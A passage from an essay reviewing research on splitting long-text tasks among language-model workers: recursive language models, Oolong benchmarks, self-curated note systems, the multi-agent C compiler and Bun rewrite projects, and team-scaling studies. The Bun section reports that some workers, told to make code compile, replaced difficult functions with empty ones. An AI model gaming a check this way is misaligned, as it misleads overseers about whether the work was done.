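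It also needs someone to think of the question. A more flexible remedy is to put a worker at the top in charge of the search. This worker can look at the first answers, decide what to ask next and choose which parts of the text other workers should read.

### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a system of this kind. The top model never receives the full text. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model its length and opening. The model then writes short programs that search the text, cut it up and call other models on the pieces. A program can make thousands of these calls in a loop and store the answers in variables. The top model receives only the beginning of any long output, so its record stays short. The system combines pointers and stored answers with a worker that decides how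 to use them.

They tested the system on four tasks. The first consists of questions about computer code, and the second of research questions whose answers are in a few of 1,000 documents. The third comes from *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues. The model receives a long list of short questions from many users and has to find, for example, which type of question is most common. Types include questions about people, places and numbers, but the list doesn't label them, so the model has to classify each question itself. In the fourth task, Oolong-Pairs, the model has to find every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked about a place or a number.

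The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the helper. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 reading directly | Repeated summarizing | Text stored outside, no helpers | Text stored outside, with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
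| Oolong | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Oolong-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they exceeded its limit of 272,000 tokens. Storing the text outside the model was enough to solve most of the problem. The system scored 88.0 without any helpers, and OpenCode, a general coding agent that kept the documents in a file, scored 94.0. Finding a few relevant documents mainly requires a good way to search.

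Helpers mattered more on Oolong, where the answer depends on nearly every line. Without them, the system had to guess the type of a question from keywords and did worse than GPT-5 reading directly. Repeated summarizing hardly improved on direct reading, but Zhang and colleagues used an even smaller model for it to save money, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to that method.

The system with helpers cost an average of 43 cents per question on Oolong, compared with 14 cents for direct reading, and 33 cents on Oolong-Pairs, compared with 16. A typical run was cheaper than direct reading, but a few runs in which the system had difficulty finding an answer raised the average. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, made thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

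Letting helpers call their own helpers had mixed results. With three levels of calls, GPT-5's score on Oolong-Pairs rose from 58.0 to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder's score on Oolong fell from 48.0 to 26.0 with two levels, apparently because it often wrote faulty code and its helpers then did the same.

People still supplied part of the method through instructions that suggested cutting the text into pieces, asking about each piece and combining the answers. The effect of such advice was clear in a separate test of long problems with many connected parts. A newer model, GPT-5.2, scored 38.7 alone and 50.6 with helpers. Detailed advice on how to divide the problems raised the score with helpers to 65.6, but similar advice lowered the score without them to 28.6. On the mathematical problems, the advice raised the score with helpers from 5.6 to 32.0.

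Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model directing such a search, and its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%, although the examples came from unrelated tasks. They trained it only in the top worker's role, since a helper just answers an ordinary question. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies trained models under a stricter rule, closer to weak HCH, in which each helper reads only the text for its own subproblem and returns only its answer.

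### Collecting facts and judging a whole text

No worker has to compare two users in Oolong-Pairs, so the result there doesn't solve the problem of the 1,770 pairs. If there are 60 users, workers can check each one separately for questions about places or numbers. If 40 qualify, a program can list all 780 pairs. The reading grows only with the number of users, because the condition specifies in advance what every worker should look for. In the mystery novel, nobody knows in advance that it matters which wrist the gardener wears his watch on.

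The artificial half of Oolong splits well for the same reason. Each item's type doesn't depend on the other items, and a program can count the types without error. Bertsch and colleagues note that asking a model about each item separately could solve these tasks. When a single model reads the whole list, combining the answers is the hard part. Telling four models the type of every item raised their scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points.

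The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. A typical question is how many spells the players cast. Even counting them depends on context, because players may discuss the same spell for many minutes, return to it much later, or agree afterwards that an event happened differently. Suppose a player casts a spell and the group decides half an hour later that it never happened. A worker who reads the first passage reports one spell. A worker who reads the second sees the group cancel a spell but never saw it cast, so a program that simply adds up the reports gets the wrong total.

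Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool that returned single remarks from the transcript and let it take up to five steps. With the tool, GPT-5 scored about 16 points lower on one episode and about 18 points lower on two episodes than it did when reading the transcript directly. A system that sent longer passages to helpers might do better than this simple one, but the result fits the view that remarks in a conversation lose much of their meaning when a worker sees them out of context.

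These questions still have short, definite answers, but many judgments about a book concern something that no single passage contains. Wu and colleagues describe a slow build-up of love or resentment, whose individual signs are too small for a chapter summary but together form a major theme. Their readers also found that the model rarely described a character's state of mind or what the writer was trying to do. The model did better on nonfiction. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but they included the four that ranked first, second, fourth and fifth for the model's summaries. This may be because nonfiction writers usually state their main points openly, though the model may also have known more about the subjects beforehand.

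A tree can reduce some of these judgments to collecting evidence. If the top worker suspects that a marriage in the novel is failing, it can ask for every sign of resentment, however slight, and read 60 short replies. This resembles Christiano's proposal to let a search suggest explanations while people judge one case at a time. But the top worker needs a reason to suspect resentment, and the summaries may not contain one.

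Even with the right question, a worker may need to compare several passages to notice a sign. Suppose the husband says "as you wish" in passages 2, 25 and 50. At first he says it eagerly, but by the end he says it whenever he wants to avoid an argument. A worker who sees only passage 50 may reasonably report that he is being polite. The tree would have to collect everything he says to his wife and give it to one worker, which works only if it is short enough for that worker to read. The people who judged Ought's arguments about film reviews had the same difficulty with opinions that a critic spread over a whole paragraph.

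### Longer context windows

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-5's is more than 130 times as large as that of the model that summarized the novels, so a single worker can now read most novels from beginning to end. Books of ordinary length no longer need to be split just to fit.

Using helpers can even lower a model's score. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two newer open models, on Oolong inputs of up to 65,536 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the text directly, 60.0 with helpers and 55.0 when the helpers had helpers. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 with helpers, but the zero is misleading because the model had found answers but failed to write them in the required form. Some of Kimi K2's losses came from similar mistakes, since it often returned program code instead of an answer.

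The harm from unnecessary splitting is clearer when the task is to find a single phrase in a long text. Reading directly, DeepSeek got every answer right in 3.6 seconds. With two levels of helpers, it took 344.5 seconds and was right 70% of the time. In one case, the system was asked for a "magic number" hidden in the text and replied with a list of magic numbers from nuclear physics. Wang ran each test only once, with 20 questions, so the exact scores are unreliable, but the results are still good evidence that splitting doesn't help every model.

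A model doesn't necessarily use a large window well. On the tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested at different lengths, their system beat GPT-5 reading the input directly whenever the input was longer than about 16,000 tokens, far below GPT-5's limit. On Oolong, most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Some of these failures had little to do with reading. At 256,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the artificial questions because it used up its reasoning allowance, though the text filled only a quarter of its window. GPT-5 attempted 83% of these questions and got 44.5% of those right. The newer GPT-5.2 got 52.8% of its attempts right but attempted only 32% of the questions, so it solved less than half as many overall.

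These models are mostly from 2025, and later ones may read long texts more reliably. But some collections remain too large for any single reading. The 1,000 documents in the test by Zhang and colleagues contain at least 6 million tokens. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), whose tests include about 500 of the *Critical Role* questions, still marks some results as missing because of context limits.

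Longer windows also change what we can conclude about short-lived workers from a success. The workers that summarized novels read about 450 words of the book at a time, which takes a person two or three minutes. The instructions for GPT-5 in the recursive system describe helpers that can each read about 500,000 characters, which would take a person around six hours. Saunders's low-bandwidth workers would see a few dozen words at most. A helper that reads a whole novel can connect the watch with the killer even if nobody asks the right question, but it leaves no intermediate answers for a supervisor to check.

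## Learning a skill through written notes, 2023–2026

A worker can look up a fact in seconds, but most skills come from practice. Workers in a question tree can pass on what they learn from practice only in writing.

### The saxophone argument

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that some skills can't be passed on through written notes. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next pupil, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. The teacher improves the instructions after every failure, but Patel is sure that no pupil would learn to play.

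Patel thinks people who use language models are in the teacher's position, because a model starts each session in the same state and they can only rewrite its instructions. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, for tasks such as making transcripts readable and picking out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and no change to the instructions made them improve the way his human editors had.

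The argument that notes can't convey a skill is strongest for skills that depend on feedback too fine to describe. A wind player adjusts lips and breath in response to the sound, and no written description can give the right pressure. Patel extends the argument to an editor's sense of what an audience likes, but expects written summaries to work better in software engineering, where most of the work is text. Even there, he found that a coding assistant would often undo an improvement they had worked out together earlier, because a summary of the session had left out the reason for it. One more sentence in the summary might have prevented this, so the example doesn't show that notes can't express the skill.

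Patel also describes writing an essay with a model. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, the suggestions improved, but the improvement was gone by the next session. The model had learned from an example, which a user could give it again in the next session. In the Kalamang tests, too, example sentences helped more than explanations of the grammar.

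The comparison also depends on the pupils' experience. Patel's pupils have never played an instrument. A clarinettist who has played for ten years may sound better on the saxophone as soon as they read that it needs looser lips, because the instruction adjusts a skill they already have. In Harth's terms, readers can learn from a note which of their primitives to use, even if it can't give them new ones.

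The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the essay in comments reproduced with it (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He thinks people learn a job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that developers could train a model in much the same way. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he sees these as differences of degree. His proposal changes the model itself, so the worker would no longer start afresh. But a worker that relies on notes also needs to judge its own work, because if it doesn't notice a failure, it will write down the wrong lesson.

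### A cheat sheet that rewrites itself

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, tested workers who leave notes for one another. A model receives a problem x<sub>i</sub> and the current notes M<sub>i</sub>, and writes an answer y<sub>i</sub>. A separate call to the same model, acting as curator, then rewrites the notes:

y<sub>i</sub> = Gen(x<sub>i</sub>, M<sub>i</sub>) and M<sub>i+1</sub> = Cur(M<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>).

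The curator keeps methods, code and advice that look useful for later problems, and corrects or deletes the rest. It gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. In a second version, the system finds the three earlier problems most similar to the new one. The curator uses those problems and the model's answers to them to revise the notes before the model starts on the new problem.

The table shows the percentage of problems that two models solved with this second version. When tested without notes, the models received the same instructions and an empty cheat sheet.

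| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no notes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, notes | GPT-4o, no notes | GPT-4o, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2020–24) | 30.1 | 40.6 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Game of 24 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Filling in missing operators | 56.4 | 97.8 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 60.1 | 68.7 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Engineering | 57.2 | 67.6 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
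| Physics | 75.6 | 82.0 | 70.8 | 75.2 |

Suzgun and colleagues emphasise larger gains because they compare the notes with a much shorter prompt. On the 2024 AIME, for instance, Claude scored 23.3% with the short prompt and 50.0% with the first version of the notes. But it scored 36.7% without notes when given the fuller instructions, which include advice on writing and running Python code, so the notes themselves added four correct answers out of 30.

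When Claude received the full record of earlier problems and answers, it solved only 26.7% of the same questions, fewer than with an empty cheat sheet. Choosing a few relevant examples worked much better. On the larger set of AIME questions, Claude scored 39.1% when given the three most similar earlier problems and no written notes, almost as high as with the curated version. On the science questions, the same method scored 63.6%, so the curator's writing seems to have helped there.

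Weaker models benefited less. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o-mini scored lower with either version of the notes than with the short prompt. Suzgun and colleagues explain that a model which seldom finds a correct solution fills its notes with faulty solutions and then has trouble using those notes. They also tried giving smaller models the notes of larger ones, with mixed results, so the same notes can help one model and not another.

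### When notes collapse

The curator has to write out the notes again after every problem. Suzgun and colleagues saw that models sometimes lost an earlier passage because they wrote only that the previous content was preserved, instead of copying it.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from running the cheat sheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model completed 66.7% of the tasks. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and its score fell to 57.1%. With no notes, it would have scored 63.7%.

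Any chain of notes loses some detail once it is full, but here the model discarded nearly everything in a single rewrite, and the few lines left were worse than having no notes. This is one case, but any system that has a model rewrite all its notes at every step runs the same risk, because one bad rewrite can erase the notes of sixty other workers.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, ACE, doesn't let any worker rewrite all the notes, which is close to Christiano's rule that workers may not alter a stored message. Each note is a separate entry with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped and how often it has misled. One call to the model attempts a task and marks which entries were useful. A second extracts lessons from the record of the attempt. A third turns the lessons into a few new entries, and an ordinary program adds them to the list and removes any redundant entries from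 it.

The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, did all three jobs. It built up its notes over up to five passes through the practice tasks, then used the notes on new tasks. In one condition, it had the correct answers to the practice tasks when it extracted lessons, and in the other it had only what it observed while working.

| Task | No notes | Notes, correct answers shown | Notes, correct answers hidden |
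|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Formula: financial calculations | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| FiNER: labelling financial terms | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |

The AppWorld figures average four measures of success. Written lessons did far better on AppWorld than raw examples, the reverse of the Kalamang result. Filling the model's context with practice tasks and their solutions raised the average only to 46.0. An app's behaviour may be easier to state as a rule than a language is, and workers wrote these rules just after running into the problems the rules describe.

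*Agentic Context Engineering* uses a fixed procedure for writing notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has agents improve that procedure, which is a meta-level strategy in the sense used earlier.

### A tool or better judgment

Much of the improvement in these experiments comes from a single reusable tool. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries the possible expressions. There are at most 7,680 of them, because four numbers can be put in 24 orders, with 64 choices of operations and five ways to place the brackets. The curator saved the program, and from then on each worker only had to run it.

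GPT-4o's score rose to 99%, but no worker had become better at arithmetic. The note would have been almost useless without a computer to run the program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the sums itself and solved 14%. The notes can hold a good method only if some worker finds it and recognises that it will be useful again.

A saved tool still helps the tree, as the rules for the derivative would. But it doesn't resolve Patel's complaint, which is about judgment that improves with experience. GPT-4o improved greatly on the puzzle and somewhat on the missing operators. On the subjects where no program gives the answer, it improved very little except in physics, where it only got back to its score with the short prompt.

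Claude's results on the science questions look more like growing judgment. Its score rose by 8.6 points, or 17 of 198 questions, and its running average climbed gradually as the notes grew, whereas GPT-4o's score on the puzzle jumped once it had saved the program. On the engineering and physics questions, Claude wrote short reference guides to the principles involved, which may have reminded it of things it already knew.

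FiNER, in the table above, is perhaps the best test of judgment in these two studies. The model has to assign terms in company reports to one of 139 categories, many of them similar, and it gets no error message when it chooses wrongly. The notes raised its score by 7.6 points when it had correct answers to learn from, but by only 0.4 points when it didn't. When the model had to learn during the test itself, without the answers, it scored 67.3%, below the 70.7% it achieved with no notes. In AppWorld, by contrast, it is usually clear when code has failed, and hiding the correct answers lowered the system's score only slightly.

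Patel's pupils can at least hear when they are playing badly. On this evidence, workers can improve a skill through notes when something outside them reliably shows whether an attempt succeeded. If they have to guess, they may record their own mistakes as lessons. But when Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted lessons, ACE still did better than the model alone unless every update was harmful.

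### Two large programs

Successive workers have built more from shared files in software than in any other field. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described an experiment at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates programs in the language C into instructions a processor can run. In July, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described how copies of a later model translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

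| | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A short specification | 535,496 lines in the language Zig |
| Code written | 100,000 lines of Rust | About a million lines added |
| Duration | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Workers at once | 16 | Up to 64 |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Shared memory | The code, progress files, lists of failed attempts | The old and new code, a translation guide, a table of memory rules |
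| Main checks | Compiler test suites and an existing compiler | The old program's test suite and reviewers |

Building the compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions. Each began with no memory of the others, in a fresh copy of the project. The worker read the progress files, chose a task and claimed it by creating a small text file, so that no other worker would start on it. When it finished, it added its changes to the shared code and deleted the claim. No worker was in charge, and each usually picked whatever problem seemed the most obvious next step. A worker that got stuck often kept a list of what it had tried. On average, a session produced 70,000 tokens, or about 50,000 words.

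This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for separate reasons. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by writing a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in that selection, and further trials could narrow it down. This let each agent look for a different bug.

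A person therefore found a way to divide the work that the workers had missed, using GCC's correct results for comparison. This still missed some failures, because some files worked separately and failed only in pairs, the same difficulty as in the mystery novel. Another testing method eventually found those pairs.

The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. On ordinary PCs it still relies on GCC for one part of the job, because its own output for that part was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to remove several such limits but mostly failed, because new features and repairs tended to break things that had worked. The project had plenty of notes by then, but it seems to have lacked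 a worker who could foresee how a change in one place would affect the rest.

Chris Lattner, who has designed several well-known compilers and languages, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed but saw the project as automating implementation, which makes design and judgment more important.

### What Sumner supplied

The workers who translated Bun had more to start from, because the old program already contained every design decision. Sumner decided to translate it almost line by line and all at once. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the old language should look in the new one, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Other workers went through the code and made a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which the new language requires programmers to state. Sumner tried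 the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

One worker translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner had found that workers tend to defend code they have written. Not knowing a colleague's reasoning is normally a disadvantage for short-lived workers, but here it made them better critics. One reviewer noticed that code which looked plausible and compiled would release memory while another component was still using it.

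The first attempts went badly in ways the guide didn't cover. Workers in the same copy of the project ran commands that hid or erased one another's changes. Later, when told to make the code compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner watched the workers for most of the 11 days and corrected their instructions rather than the code, much as Patel's teacher does after each pupil. This worked because each lesson could be stated in a sentence. For example, he told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

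The workers also had very good feedback. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the system divided among 64 workers. A test suite with more than a million checks followed. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and eventually every test passed on all six kinds of machine.

Users later found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, all of which the team has fixed. One arose because a worker entered 64 as a temporary value for the size of a storage block and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. No later worker did so, and no test caught it. This cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.

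Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The new version is in wide use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of its source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Together the two projects are strong evidence that workers without memory can extend and repair something that none of them has read in full, but weaker evidence that such workers can decide what to build or how to divide the work, because Carlini and Sumner made many of those decisions.

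### Which tasks gain from more workers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams under more controlled conditions. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. In some teams, the members worked separately and pooled their results. In others, they reported to a coordinator, discussed the problem among themselves, or did both. A team received the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

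| Task | Change in success with a team, from worst to best arrangement |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time. Researching a merger, for instance, means searching regulatory filings, news and other sources that don't depend on one another. A single agent searches them in turn and runs out of steps before it gets far into any of them, while a team can search them all at once.

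In the Minecraft tasks, a player makes objects from materials. A single agent can build a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and making the wall. The team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to build. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the materials. Messages between the agents used up steps they needed for the task, and the success rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2% with a coordinator.

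Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than one agent when that agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The tendency is rough because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in the results. They report error multipliers of 17.2 for separate workers and 4.4 for workers with a coordinator. These multipliers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

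The software result may differ from those of the compiler and Bun projects because each software task was to repair one fault, whose cause and remedy one agent can usually follow from beginning to end. The two large projects had thousands of separate faults to repair at a time. When the compiler project reached a single large task, the kernel, its 16 agents did no better than one until Carlini found a way to split the task.

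Adding workers can also increase the number of tokens each one uses. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. The average number of tokens used per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose with each additional agent.

None of this refutes Christiano's proposal, which allows a group of copies to use far more resources than one worker. The Minecraft results are still a warning against dividing every task by default, because one worker should do some tasks alone. Someone has to recognise which tasks those are before the work begins.

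### What the workers already knew

The compiler's workers had no access to the internet, so what they knew about C, Rust and compilers came from their training. They used their notes to record where the project stood and which attempts had failed, and didn't need to explain what a compiler is. Carlini had set the same project for earlier models in the series. Opus 4.5 wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't handle any big real program, while Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile the Linux kernel. Better workers probably account for a large part of the difference, though the arrangement of the workers may also have changed.

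Success on these projects therefore doesn't show that notes can teach a wholly new concept. A model that reads "use a brute-force search" can already interpret the instruction and program the search. The workers in Yudkowsky's challenge, by contrast, would have to write notes about curvature for readers who had never encountered the idea.

AppWorld comes somewhat closer. Workers discovered by trial how particular apps behave, which isn't general knowledge and which nobody had told them. Their notes helped later workers, even with the correct answers hidden. But the notes used ideas such as files, passwords and error messages, which every worker already understood.

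Researchers could test for a new concept by inventing a subject with unfamiliar rules and having a series of workers explore it and write notes. Fresh workers would then read the notes and try problems that the notes don't answer directly. Researchers could compare their scores with those of workers who had no notes, to measure what the notes contributed, and with those of one worker who had stayed for the whole exploration, to measure what was lost in writing. The subject would need some invented ideas as well as invented names, or the workers could translate it into a subject they already knew.

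### Workers who stay longer

The problem depends on workers stopping early, which is becoming less true of AI models. In his reply to Patel in June 2025, Greenblatt wrote that models couldn't match a person who had three hours for a software task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, now estimates that the strongest ones can complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours. METR measures a task's length by how long the person would take, though the model may finish much sooner, and counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time.

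Single sessions can still be fairly short. Sixteen agents working without a break for two weeks would total 5,376 hours, so the sessions that built the compiler averaged less than three hours. A long session may also be partly a series of short ones joined by notes. Patel describes Claude Code as condensing its record into a summary every 30 minutes and continuing from it. Whatever the summary leaves out is unavailable for the rest of the session, as it would be to a new worker, which is how his hard-won improvement was lost.

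The 45% tendency suggests that dividing the work will help less often as single workers become more capable. Developers who care only about results will then have little reason to divide the work. The security and inspection reasons for using short-lived workers are unaffected, but developers who act on them may have to accept worse results.

Workers might also stop needing notes. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn on the job as easily as a person does. Another commenter on his essay, who helped write the forecast AI 2027, gives the same odds for the end of 2028 and expects developers to achieve this by retraining a model on its recent work, first weekly and later daily. That would answer the saxophone argument, because the pupil would no longer have to leave. However, notes are easier to correct than what a model has learned in its weights because, as Zhang and colleagues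 point out, people can read a list of notes and delete a wrong entry.
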